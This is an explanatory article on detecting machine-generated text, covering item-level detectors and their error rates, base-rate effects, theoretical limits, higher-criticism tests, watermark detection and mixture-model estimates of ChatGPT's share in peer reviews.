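# Detecting machine-generated data from population statistics rather than individual items

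## Classifying single items and measuring whole datasets

Detecting machine-generated data means inferring, from the finished data, whether a computer model or a person produced it. The problem became practical after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Large language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next word, now produce school essays, product reviews, survey answers and entire websites very cheaply. Teachers, editors, survey researchers and companies that train new models have reasons to want to know which material people produced.

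Researchers detect machine-generated data at the level of single items or whole populations. An item-level detector scores one text, answer or record and labels it human or machine. Population-level detection covers any method whose result describes a set of items. For example, the result might be an estimate that a language model wrote about a tenth of the reviews on a shopping site, without identifying which ones. That share is called the prevalence, written α. Population-level methods often use item-level scores as input.

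### How an item-level detector reaches a verdict

An item-level detector computes a score for a text and compares it with a threshold. Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the score.

Some detectors measure how predictable the text is. A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and perplexity combines those probabilities into one number. For a text of n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ). If the model gave every word a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity is 10; at one in a hundred, it is 100. Language models tend to produce text with low perplexity, so low perplexity counts as evidence that a machine wrote the text. But people also write predictable prose, especially in a second language or a technical field. Famous texts are also a problem because models have memorized them. Emi and Spero (2024) point out in *Technical Report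 on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* that perplexity methods fail on the Declaration of Independence.

Emi and Spero's own product, Pangram, belongs to the other family of detectors, which learn from labeled examples. They began with a pool of about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier and had language models write "mirrors", texts that closely match the content of a human original. They trained a neural network to tell the two apart. They then ran the partly trained network over the human pool, added the documents it wrongly flagged and their mirrors to the training set, and trained again. GPTZero, another commercial detector, has a reputation as a perplexity tool, but Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe it in the company's technical report, *GPTZero*, as a neural network trained on labeled texts.

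Either way, someone has to choose the threshold, and the choice trades one kind of error against another. The false-positive rate is the share of human items that the detector wrongly flags, and sensitivity is the share of machine items that it flags. A looser threshold raises both. A third measure, AUROC, does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random machine item scores as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

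A detector can rank texts well and still have a badly set threshold. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors on Kazakh, found this problem in models trained for the language, which ranked texts almost perfectly (AUROC 0.998). One public detector flagged 81.4% of human passages, and its AUROC of 0.292 means that it usually scored human text as more machine-like than machine text.

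The percentage a detector reports is not necessarily a probability. Schnell (2026) notes in *Who Wrote This?* that "98% AI-generated" could mean a transformed model score, a percentile against some reference collection, or the fraction of sentences that look machine-made. Adam and colleagues similarly object that a 50% score from a two-way classifier could mean either certainty that half the text is AI-written or a 50% chance that all of it is.

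### One detector, a thousand essays

Suppose a university receives 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, and runs a detector with 80% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate. The detector flags 98 essays: 80 of the 100 machine-written ones and 18 of the 900 human ones. People wrote nearly one in five of the flagged essays, and the detector's output doesn't show which ones.

That proportion depends heavily on how common machine writing is to begin with, the base rate, even though the detector stays the same:

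| Machine-written essays in 1,000 | Machine essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Human share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| 20 | 16 | about 20 | 55% |
| 100 | 80 | 18 | 18% |
| 500 | 400 | 10 | 2% |

An instructor who wants to accuse one student needs the value in the last column, which cannot be calculated without knowing the prevalence of machine-written essays. Even with a better detector, the prevalence matters. Schnell gives the example of a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. If 1% of essays are machine-written, only about 16% of its flags are correct.

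Detectors may also repeatedly misclassify the same people's writing. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written English-test essays by non-native speakers. The average false-positive rate was 61.3%, and all seven detectors flagged the same 18 essays. Having ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary made the essays look more human to the detectors, and the rate fell to 11.6%. Those detectors are old now, and Emi and Spero reported no false positives for Pangram on the same 91 essays. Still, agreement between two detectors is weak confirmation if both react to the same feature of someone's prose.

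The detector did better on the total, flagging 98 essays when 100 were machine-written. This was partly luck, because 20 misses and 18 false alarms nearly canceled. If 500 of the essays were machine-written, the raw count would be about 410. But the bias is predictable, so anyone who knows the two error rates can correct the count with a short formula, without knowing which essays were misclassified. With 100 machine-written essays, chance would move the count by about six either way, and the corrected total would fall within about 15 of the true number in 19 cases out of 20.

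The two error rates have to hold for the essays being measured. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, checked the false positive rate using nearly 7,500 applications submitted to an American public policy master's program from 2020 to 2025. ChatGPT was released one day before the 2022 deadline, so any essay flagged up to then was almost certainly a false positive. GPTZero's strictest label flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of essays from 2020 to 2022 and 29.4% in 2025. False positives can't explain a jump that large unless the detector's behavior on human essays changed drastically.

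The same label looks worse as evidence against individuals. Applicants each submitted several essays, so an applicant's chance of at least one false flag averaged 0.8%, or about one honest applicant in 125. The researchers could not measure sensitivity because nobody knows who really used AI, and they think their figures probably understate its use.

### How accurate detectors were in 2026

The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors in the versions available in June 2026. The human-written samples were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established authors, all from before 2022 and split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Three leading models of the time (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) were each given five passages by an author and wrote a new piece in the same style. Each model then wrote a second piece on the same topic from a bare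 prompt such as "Write a short story about a lost dog".

| Error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged (of 495) | 0 | 0 | 19 (4%) |
| Plainly prompted AI passages missed (of 297) | 0 | 2 (1%) | 1 (under 1%) |
| Author-imitating AI passages missed (of 297) | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |

These strong results show that current detectors do much better than guessing. Zero errors in 495 passages is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%, or somewhat more, since five passages by one author are not independent tests. Of Originality.ai's 19 false alarms, 16 were on fiction.

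The bottom row matters more for measuring datasets. Putting five sample passages in a prompt, which takes no technical skill, lowered Pangram's sensitivity from 100% to 90%. In scientific writing, the three tools missed between 24% and 29% of imitations, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 that Gemini wrote. A detector's sensitivity therefore depends on the genre, the model and what the writer asked for, so an analyst can't look up a single figure. Epoch AI tested only this way of evading detection, not paraphrasing tools, which can lower sensitivity further.

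Results for the leading detectors are also a poor guide to how others perform. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, ran ten of its own articles from 2020 to 2022 through five detectors. According to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*, Pangram scored all ten at 0% AI, ZeroGPT gave scores from 5% to 76%, and Sidekicker rated every article at 71% or higher. The Guild advises never basing a decision on a detector alone, even a good one.

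### Three questions about a set

Population-level detection answers three questions that are easy to run together.

In the admissions case, the goal is to estimate α, the fraction of the set that is machine-made, with a margin of error. A journal editor might use such an estimate to decide whether a policy on AI use is working.

To test whether a dataset contains any machine-generated items, an analyst can compare it with data known to come from humans and check whether the two differ by more than chance would explain. A survey company could compare this year's answers with those from 2021. Such a difference doesn't show how much of the data is machine-generated, and it could have another cause, because people's answers also change between years.

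Is this one source a machine? The items now share an origin, such as an account or a website, and the verdict falls on the source as a whole. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, built a classifier for websites whose prose is mostly machine-written. It scores 15 pages per site with Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two language models, and takes the 10th, 20th and so on up to the 90th percentile of the page scores. A simple linear classifier then labels the site from those nine numbers. With one page per site, the system wrongly flagged 0.70% of the other sites and missed 15.2% of the machine-dominated ones. With 15 pages the errors were 0.12% and 1.5%. (These are cautious figures, which nine in ten of their random trials matched or beat.)

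Base rates matter for websites as well as students. He and Govindan calculate that if 5% of sites were machine-dominated and the false-positive rate were 1%, about one in six flagged sites would be flagged wrongly, even if the classifier caught every machine-dominated site. They therefore worked hard to get the rate below 1%. They then classified a sample of sites from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found that the machine-dominated share had risen from 2.0% in late 2022 to 20.9% in 2026. They call this a lower bound because the free detectors they used often miss text from the newest models.

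### What counts as machine-generated

All of these numbers rest on the assumption that each item is either human or machine, but much real writing is a mix. A person might draft an essay and have a model fix the grammar, write every sentence from a model's outline, or supply the argument and rewrite the model's draft. Schnell argues that asking where the boundary lies wrongly assumes there is only one, because who supplied the ideas, who chose the words and who revised them are separate questions.

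Researchers do not share a definition of LLM-generated text either, as Geng and Poibeau (2025) show in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*. GPTZero labels a human draft that a model has polished as "AI", whereas He and Govindan had models polish human-written web pages and counted the resulting sites as *not* machine-dominated. The two detectors could therefore give the same page different labels without either making a mistake.

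Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, measured how much detectors' error rates depend on the definition of AI text. They recorded people writing with and without a language model in an editor that logged every change, so they knew the origin of each word in 362 texts. On average, about half the words came from the model, and a text switched between human and machine some 23 times. When a text counted as AI if at least half of it came from the model, GPTZero wrongly flagged 11.5% of the texts below that threshold and Pangram 15.5%, with a "mixed" verdict treated as a flag. When the rule forbade AI sentences but allowed language polishing, the two tools flagged 54% and 60% of the permitted sentences. Both tools had no false positives on Epoch AI's purely human passages. They look unreliable here because these definitions depend on how a text was written, and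 a detector has access only to the words, not to the request that produced them.

Edited text also differs from what many detectors learned to recognize. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compared 45,000 human and fully generated texts with 273,420 texts that models had edited, and found that editing did not leave the style that marks full generation. One response, *MixDetect* (2026), drops the yes-or-no label. It scores each word for AI editing and combines how widely and how heavily a text was edited into one total. Light editing throughout a text can therefore produce the same total as heavy editing in a few places.

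Estimates of prevalence also depend on what counts as machine-written. For the 2025 admissions essays, Isley and colleagues got 23.2% with Pangram's "AI" label, 29.4% with GPTZero's strictest label, and 53.7% when they also counted GPTZero's "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts. That loosest rule flagged under 2% of essays from before ChatGPT, so false positives explain little of the gap. Much of it comes from whether the count includes partly machine-written essays.

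## Why many samples can show what one sample cannot

People and language models sometimes write the same sentences, and when they do, no detector can tell from the words who wrote them. The overlap between human and machine writing therefore sets a minimum error rate for every item-level detector. Statisticians measure this overlap with the total variation distance, δ, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. When δ is small, single texts are nearly impossible to classify, but a large set of texts from the same source is much easier to classify.

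### The ceiling for a single text

Schnell pictures two lotteries over all possible essays. Essay x comes out of the human lottery with probability P(x) and out of the machine lottery with probability Q(x). Adding up the smaller of the two probabilities over every essay gives the overlap, and δ is the remainder:

δ = 1 − Σ min{P(x), Q(x)} = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Equivalently, δ is the largest difference between the two sources in how often any yes-or-no feature of a text occurs. If δ is 0.1, a feature can be at most 10 percentage points more common in machine text than in human text, however a detector combines vocabulary, syntax and punctuation. A detector's flag is such a feature, so its sensitivity can exceed its false-positive rate by at most δ. With δ at 0.1 and a false-positive rate of 2%, a detector can catch at most 12% of machine texts. If half the texts are machine-written, any detector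 is wrong at least (1 − δ)/2 = 45% of the time.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a ceiling on AUROC, which also equals the area under the curve of sensitivity against false-positive rate. Since the curve can never rise more than δ above the diagonal that represents guessing, the area under it obeys

AUROC ≤ ½ + δ − δ²/2

A detector judging a single sample can reach an AUROC of at most 0.595 when δ, the total variation distance between human and machine text, is 0.1, and at most 0.875 when δ is 0.5. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that as language models get better at imitating people, δ may shrink and detection may become harder for any detector.

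The theorem doesn't specify δ, but δ must be at least any detector's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. Pangram made no errors on Epoch AI's human passages or on its AI passages written from plain prompts, so δ must be close to 1 for 500-word texts of that kind. Three years of better models had not made such AI text look human. The ceiling matters more for short items, such as one-line survey answers, which contain little evidence of their origin.

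### What a set of texts adds

The formula describes a detector that sees one text. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that in many practical cases there are more. Someone who wants to know whether a Twitter account is a bot can read all its posts. The thing to classify is then the whole collection, and collections from two sources differ more than single texts do. If δₙ is the distance between the distributions of human and machine sets of n texts, then

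δₙ = 1 − exp(−nC + o(n))

C is a constant called the Chernoff information, which is positive whenever the two distributions differ, and o(n) stands for terms that become negligible relative to n. The distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows.

To see how this works, suppose some feature appears in 45% of human texts and 55% of machine texts, and the two are otherwise identical, so that δ = 0.1. The best test simply counts how many texts have the feature:

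| Texts in the set | Distance between human and machine sets | Lowest possible average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.24 | 38% |
| 100 | 0.68 | 16% |
| 500 | 0.98 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | under 0.1% |

The expected difference in the count grows in proportion to n, while chance fluctuations grow only as the square root of n. Chakraborty and colleagues put the number of texts needed to reach an AUROC of A on the order of (1/δ²) · log(1/(1 − A)), so halving δ quadruples the number. This rule is right when the machine has human habits in slightly different proportions, but it overestimates the number when the machine does something people never do. If 10% of a model's texts contained a phrase that no person ever wrote, δ would again be 0.1, but a sample of 30 texts would include the phrase, and so reveal the model, 96% of the time.

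The result depends on three assumptions, and real datasets often violate all of them.

More samples help most when the texts are independent. Posts in the same thread share a topic and a mood, so the twentieth adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of items by 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where c is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. With 1,000 posts in threads of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the set is worth about 345 independent posts. Chakraborty and colleagues also proved a version of their sample-size result for dependent texts, in which the number of texts needed rises with cluster size and correlation (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*).

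The theory also assumes that both distributions are known, because the best test compares the probability of the whole set under the human distribution with its probability under the machine distribution. In practice, neither distribution is known exactly, so analysts estimate both from a reference corpus, which is data of known origin.

The last assumption is that the set is entirely human-written or entirely machine-generated. This is reasonable for posts from a bot account but wrong for a set of student essays or product reviews, where the machine share might be 10%.

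### One word in 1,200 documents

Suppose a word appears in 5% of human documents and 7% of machine documents. The word is almost useless for classifying any single document. If half of all documents are machine-written, one that contains the word has a 58% chance of being machine-written, and using the word as a detector gives an AUROC of 0.51.

Suppose a set of 1,200 documents is either all human or all machine. The word will appear in about 60 documents if the set is human, with a standard deviation of 7.5, and in about 84 if it is machine-made. An analyst who calls the set machine-made whenever 73 or more documents contain the word will raise a false alarm on about 5% of human sets and catch about 90% of machine sets.

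Mixed sets are much harder. If a share α of the documents is machine-made, the word appears in a fraction p = 0.05 + 0.02α of them. For the same 5% false-alarm rate and 90% chance of detection (statisticians call the latter power), the number of documents required is roughly

n = [(1.645 √(0.05 × 0.95) + 1.282 √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.05)]²

| Machine-made share of the set | Documents containing the word | Documents needed |
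|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7% | about 1,200 |
| 50% | 6% | about 4,400 |
| 10% | 5.2% | about 100,000 |
| 1% | 5.02% | about 10 million |

Cutting the machine share tenfold cuts the gap from 2 percentage points to 0.2. The number of documents required is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so it rises almost a hundredfold. A single word provides weak evidence, so real methods combine many. This greatly reduces the number needed, but a smaller machine share still requires many more documents.

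### More data does not remove bias

A company with a review site or a web archive could plausibly have a hundred thousand documents, but the 5% is a bigger problem.

The simplest way to estimate the machine share α is to measure the fraction f of documents that contain the word and compute α = (f − 0.05)/0.02. The estimators covered under "Estimating the machine-written share from word frequencies" are more elaborate but follow the same logic. Human use of the word may rise after the analyst collects the reference corpus, perhaps because its subject comes into the news or people pick the word up from chatbot answers. If it rises from 5% to 5.5%, a set with no machine text gives an estimate of (0.055 − 0.05)/0.02 = 25%.

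With 1,200 documents, this estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 65 percentage points either way, so a careful analyst would conclude nothing. The margin falls to 7 points with 100,000 documents and to under one with 10 million. But the interval closes in on 25% when the true answer is zero, so extra data makes the analyst more confident in the wrong number. More data also makes the yes-or-no test less reliable, because the drift raises its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 20% on 1,200 documents and to practically 100% on 100,000.

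In this example, drift exceeds the typical random error once the set has about 2,000 documents, and collecting more then helps little. Choosing a word with a larger gap between human and machine use helps more, because the bias equals the drift divided by that gap. For a word that appears in 5% of human and 25% of machine documents, the same half-point drift would add only 2.5 points to the estimate. Averaging over many words also helps if they drift in different directions, but a change of subject tends to move whole groups of words together. Two-sample tests, including the kernel tests described under "Testing whether two datasets come from the same source", have the same problem, since a large enough sample will make any difference between two datasets statistically significant, whatever caused it.

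### A few machine items among many human ones

Counting a word treats every document alike, which is inefficient when a few machine items are mixed with many human ones. If each item has a score, an analyst can look for a surplus of high scores, where machine items should be overrepresented. David Donoho and Jiashun Jin worked out the theory in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004), using covert radio signals and early signs of a bioweapon attack as examples.

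Suppose there are n items, with scores scaled so that those of human items follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Under the alternative hypothesis, a fraction n^(−β) of the items are machine-generated, and their scores follow the same curve shifted upward by √(2r log n). So β determines how rare the machine-generated items are, and r determines the size of the shift. With a million items and β = 0.6, about 250 are machine-generated. The shift is 1.7 standard deviations at r = 0.1 and 4.1 at r = 0.6.

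For β between ½ and ¾, a test can detect that shifted items are present, with error rates that fall to zero as n grows, if r is greater than β − ½. For β above ¾, where shifted items are rarer, r must be greater than (1 − √(1 − β))². Below these thresholds, even the best test becomes no better than guessing as n grows. Reliably identifying which items are shifted requires r greater than β. At β = 0.6, for example, r must be above 0.1 for detection and above 0.6 for identification.

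Between those two values, an analyst can show that a set contains machine items but not which ones they are. At β = 0.6, however, once r passes about 0.135, each of the very highest scores becomes evidence on its own, and the analyst may be able to identify a few machine items. Most machine items remain mixed in with human items that have the same scores.

Donoho and Jin simulated a case of this sort, with 1,000 shifted items in a million and a shift of about 2.04 standard deviations. In a million human items, about 1,350 would score above 3 by chance, give or take 37. The shifted items add about 170 more, an excess of more than four standard deviations, which is very hard to attribute to chance. The mixture is therefore detectable, but only one in nine of the items above 3 is shifted. Labeling every item above 3 as machine-generated would be wrong almost 90% of the time and would still miss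 five in six of the shifted items.

The analyst doesn't know in advance where to draw the line. Donoho and Jin's solution, higher criticism, tries many lines and keeps the most surprising result. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and proudly found 11 significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5. To apply the idea, convert each score to a p-value, the probability that a human item would score at least that high. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compute

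HC = max over i of √n · (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

Here i/n is the fraction of items at least as extreme as the i-th, and p₍ᵢ₎ is the fraction expected if every item were human-written. The maximum usually runs over the smaller half of the p-values. Higher criticism detects the presence of shifted items everywhere above the boundary, and the analyst doesn't need to know β or r.

That guarantee holds only as n goes to infinity, and near the boundary a very large sample can still be too small. With β = 0.5 and r = 0.05, the shifted items are detectable in theory. But Donoho and Jin calculated that even with ten billion items, the expected signal would be 2.29, below the roughly 2.50 that higher criticism can reach on pure noise.

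The method also needs an accurate estimate of how often human text gets very high scores. In the simulation, the only evidence of shifted items is that 0.152% of items scored above 3 when the analyst expected 0.135%. The result would look the same if human writers produced high scores slightly more often than the reference corpus suggested. Genetics researchers have the same problem. In *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), Donoho and Jin explain that the null distribution gene data follow often differs from the one theory predicts, and they rescale the scores before testing.

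### Higher criticism on language-model text

In *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023), Idan Kashtan and Alon Kipnis used higher criticism to look for a few human sentences in a mostly machine-written article, the reverse of the usual problem. The article is the set and its sentences are the items. They computed each sentence's perplexity and compared it with that of machine-written sentences of the same length to get a p-value. They left out sentences of about ten tokens or fewer (a token is a word or part of one), which were too short for the measure to work, and combined the remaining p-values with a version of higher criticism.

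In one experiment, a human editor altered between 10% and 29% of the sentences in each of 18 biographies written by GPT-3.5, which were 51 to 80 sentences long. The edited version scored higher than the original in every case, but a real investigator wouldn't have both versions to compare. When each article was judged on its own at the 5% level, with the language model Phi-2 used to compute perplexity, the higher criticism test caught 12 of the 18 edited articles. It also wrongly flagged 3 of the 18 unedited ones, when about one false alarm would be expected. With GPT-2 it caught 6 and flagged no unedited articles. This is modest performance on text from an old model, although in a separate comparison higher criticism did better than relying on the single most suspicious sentence or training an ordinary classifier on whole articles.

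Kashtan and Kipnis suggest that much of their analysis carries over to machine text hidden in human text. The mathematics does carry over, but calibration is harder. They could learn what unedited articles look like by generating as many GPT-3.5 sentences as they liked. Calibration is harder for a researcher looking for machine text in human data because it requires the distribution of human writing, which can't be generated on demand.

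A watermarking developer uses a secret key to influence the model's choice of words, and someone with the key can later check whether a text's words match it. Human text matches the key only by chance, whoever wrote it, so the analyst knows the exact distribution of match scores for human writing. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) treats an edited watermarked text as a sparse mixture, in which some tokens still carry the signal and the rest are noise. Replacing 5% of the tokens in a 400-token text with synonyms cut the power of an existing detection rule from 87.8% to 64.7%, and replacing the 5% with the strongest signal cut it to 30.2%.

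The existing rules add up evidence over all tokens, which wastes information when few of them carry a signal. In a text of n tokens, let n^(−p) be the fraction in which the watermark survives, and let n^(−q) measure how much freedom the model had in choosing each word, since a watermark can't influence a nearly certain choice. Li and colleagues prove that detection is possible when q + 2p is below 1, whereas adding up the evidence requires q + p below ½. No test works if the surviving fraction is extremely small. For 10,000 tokens with q = 0.2, and ignoring constants, the watermark must survive in about 2.5% of tokens for the best test and about 6.3% for a sum. Li and colleagues' test reaches the better boundary by comparing the whole distribution of p-values with the one expected from human text, much as higher criticism does. *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling*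 (2024) uses the same mixture of tokens with and without a signal for a different watermark, and also finds that a simple sum needs a stronger signal than the best test does.

### When there is no single human distribution

All the unwatermarked cases need a distribution of human writing, and it's not obvious that a single one exists. Ghosal and colleagues noted in 2023 that treating human writing as "monolithic" is unrealistic. Garland (2026) worked out the consequences for universities in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*. An instructor who wonders whether a student wrote an essay has to compare it with that student's writing, which the instructor usually doesn't know. Some students write more like a language model than others, which better detectors can't change.

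Suppose a fraction π of students write so much like the machine that their total variation distance from it is at most δ. Any detector flags those students' own essays almost as often as it flags machine essays, so its false-positive rate, averaged over all students, is at least

π × (sensitivity − δ)

In Garland's example, 10% of students have writing within a distance of 0.05 of the machine's. A detector with 80% sensitivity must wrongly flag at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5% of honest essays, or about 750 in 10,000. If the university caps every student's false-positive rate at 1%, a detector can catch at most 6% of machine-written essays, because the cap must hold even for the student whose writing is most like the machine's.

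The proof is sound, but nobody has measured π or δ, as Garland acknowledges, and there is evidence that the example is too pessimistic for current text. Garland partly bases his case that the numbers are plausible on the 2023 experiment with non-native speakers' essays, which may show only that the detectors of the time were bad. GPTZero's strictest label flagged at most 0.3% of the admissions essays written before ChatGPT. If its sensitivity on that kind of essay were 80%, which is a guess, the inequality would imply that at most 0.4% of applicants write in this machine-like way.

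Garland's results cover a single document judged on its own. He notes that collecting several samples from each student might help, because earlier work shows how that student writes. New texts can then be compared with it.

Variety among writers is less of a problem for a set written by many people. A random sample from a population of writers has a single distribution, which is the average of the individual ones weighted by how common each kind of writer is. No individual needs to match this average. But the reference corpus must contain the same mix of people as the set, because a change in the mix can be mistaken for machine text. Suppose one group of writers uses the word from the earlier example in 4% of documents and another group uses it in 10%. If the second group makes up a sixth of the population, the overall rate is 5%. If its share grows to a quarter, the rate rises to 5.5%,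 and the estimate is again 25% machine text, although this time no one has changed how they write.

A matched reference can make a large difference. According to Schnell, Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test. They reported near-perfect separation of human and ChatGPT essays and found no evidence of a disadvantage for non-native speakers.

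Higher criticism needs the most closely matched reference corpus, because it looks for small groups with unusual scores. The 1,000 shifted items in Donoho and Jin's simulation could just as well be essays by 1,000 people who naturally write a little like a language model. If the reference corpus includes such writers in the right proportion, their scores are part of the human distribution and the surplus of unusual scores disappears. If it leaves them out, more data will make the false signal stronger.

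## Estimating the machine-written share from word frequencies

The one-word estimate of a dataset's machine-written share, α, works for any word, given three numbers: how often the word appears in the dataset (f), how often people use it (p), and how often the machine does (q). The share is then

α = (f − p)/(q − p)

This method doesn't require classifying individual texts. The hard part is estimating p, a word's frequency in human writing, and q, its frequency in machine-written text. Researchers usually estimate p from writing that predates ChatGPT. They either estimate q by having a language model do the same writing task and counting its words, or do without q and accept a lower bound on α, the machine-written share.

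### Fitting a mixture of human and machine sentences

In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) studied how much ChatGPT was contributing to peer review at AI conferences. Peer reviews are researchers' assessments of each other's submissions, and several large conferences publish them.

The human reference corpus consists of about 40,000 reviews from the 2018 to 2022 editions of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all written before ChatGPT's release. The machine corpus consists of reviews that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, wrote when given the papers and the conference's review questions. Using the same task for both corpora matters because machine-written news articles, for example, would also differ from peer reviews in subject and genre, and the estimate would mix those differences with the difference in origin.

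Next they counted adjectives. For each adjective t, p(t) is the fraction of human sentences that contain it, and q(t) is the fraction of machine sentences that do. They chose adjectives because adverbs, verbs and nouns gave less stable results, and they left out the technical keywords that authors had listed for their papers. The probability of a whole sentence x under the human distribution is then

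P(x) = ∏ p(t) over the adjectives in x × ∏ (1 − p(t)) over the adjectives not in x

and Q(x) is the same product with q(t). This treats adjectives as if they appeared independently of each other, which isn't true of real prose. But no corpus is large enough to estimate the probability of every possible sentence directly.

The last step is the mixture model. Each sentence comes from the machine distribution with probability α and otherwise from the human one, so its probability is (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x). For n sentences, the log-likelihood is

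L(α) = Σ log((1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ))

The estimate is the α that makes L(α) largest, meaning the share that makes the observed sentences least surprising.

Suppose the vocabulary contains just one word, which appears in 1% of human sentences and 10% of machine sentences, and it turns up in 37 of 1,000 sentences. A random sentence contains the word with probability 0.01 + 0.09α, so

L(α) = 37 log(0.01 + 0.09α) + 963 log(0.99 − 0.09α)

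Suppose a word appears in 1% of human-written sentences and 10% of machine-written ones, and 37 of the 1,000 sentences in a corpus contain it. If the machine-written share, α, were 10%, about 19 sentences should contain the word, and if it were 50%, about 55. The likelihood is highest when the expected count equals the observed one, so 0.01 + 0.09α = 0.037, and the estimate of α is 30%. The 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, which is why the real method uses many words.

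An item-level detector that flagged every sentence with the word would do badly here. At α = 30%, it would catch the 30 machine sentences that contain the word, miss the other 270, and wrongly flag 7 human sentences. The mixture estimate accounts for the 270 because it uses the machine corpus, in which nine in ten sentences lack the word.

When the method uses hundreds of adjectives, a sentence affects the estimate more if its adjectives strongly favor one source. Liang and colleagues' method also needs little computation, about 68 arithmetic operations per sentence compared with 2.7 billion for a neural-network classifier.

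### Recovering a known share

To check the method, Liang and colleagues mixed machine-written reviews into human reviews from before ChatGPT in known proportions, then estimated those proportions. They used reviews from ICLR 2023 and from two conferences outside the reference corpus, NeurIPS (machine learning) and CoRL (robotics). For comparison, they trained BERT, an older neural language model, on the same reference data to classify sentences, and counted the sentences it flagged as machine-written.

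| True machine share | Mixture, ICLR 2023 | Mixture, NeurIPS 2022 | Mixture, CoRL 2022 | BERT count, ICLR 2023 | BERT count, NeurIPS 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 11.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% | 6.1% |
| 25% | 23.3% | 24.1% | 23.2% | 18.8% | 13.8% |

Across every tested share of machine-written text, the mixture estimate was off by less than 1.8 percentage points on ICLR reviews and by at most 2.4 points on the other conferences. BERT's largest errors were 6.2 points on ICLR and 11.2 points on the other conferences. Three ready-made detectors failed on single sentences from reviews. One flagged over 99% of them whatever the true share, and another flagged about 0.2%.

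This comparison somewhat overstates the mixture method's advantage, because the BERT figures are raw counts. BERT's errors on ICLR reviews are regular enough that an analyst who knew its error rates could correct for most of them. But BERT caught fewer machine-written sentences in NeurIPS reviews, so a correction based on ICLR reviews would still give an estimate of about 18% when the true share is 25%. The mixture method was almost as accurate on NeurIPS reviews as on ICLR reviews.

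The mixture estimates are a little high when the true share is near zero and a little low when it is near 25%. At a true share of zero, the ICLR estimate was 1.6 points too high, far more than its margin of error of 0.1 points. Liang and colleagues did not test shares above 25%, and some later estimates are well above that.

The choice of model affects the estimate more than the choice of prompt. When GPT-4 wrote the test reviews from a different prompt, the worst error on ICLR reviews rose to 2.8 points. When GPT-3.5 wrote the machine reference corpus and GPT-4 wrote the test reviews, a true share of 10% came out as 14.7%, compared with 12.1% when GPT-3.5 wrote both.

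### What the method found in peer reviews

The estimated share of machine-written sentences in ICLR reviews rose from 1.6% in the 2023 reviews, which predate ChatGPT, to 10.6% in the 2024 reviews. The estimate rose from 1.9% to 9.1% at NeurIPS and from 2.4% to 6.5% at CoRL. The highest estimate was 16.9% at EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing, for which no earlier reviews were available. The estimate for Nature's family of journals did not rise significantly, with 1.0% in 2022 and 1.6% in 2023.

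The published margins of error are a few tenths of a percentage point, but the estimates vary much more than that with the choice of vocabulary. Counting verbs instead of adjectives gives 13.5% for ICLR and 20.6% for EMNLP, and counting nouns gives 12.5% and 25.5%. Adjectives did best in validation, so the 16.9% they give is probably the best single figure for EMNLP, though a reasonable range is a sixth to a quarter.

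α estimates the share of sentences ChatGPT wrote, so it doesn't show how many reviewers used it. An α of 10.6% could mean that about a tenth of reviewers had ChatGPT write their whole reviews, or that every reviewer had it write about a tenth of theirs. Liang and colleagues think few reviewers generated whole reviews, and suggest that many had ChatGPT expand their notes. Light proofreading barely changes the estimate, as "What paraphrasing and obfuscation do to aggregate estimates" explains.

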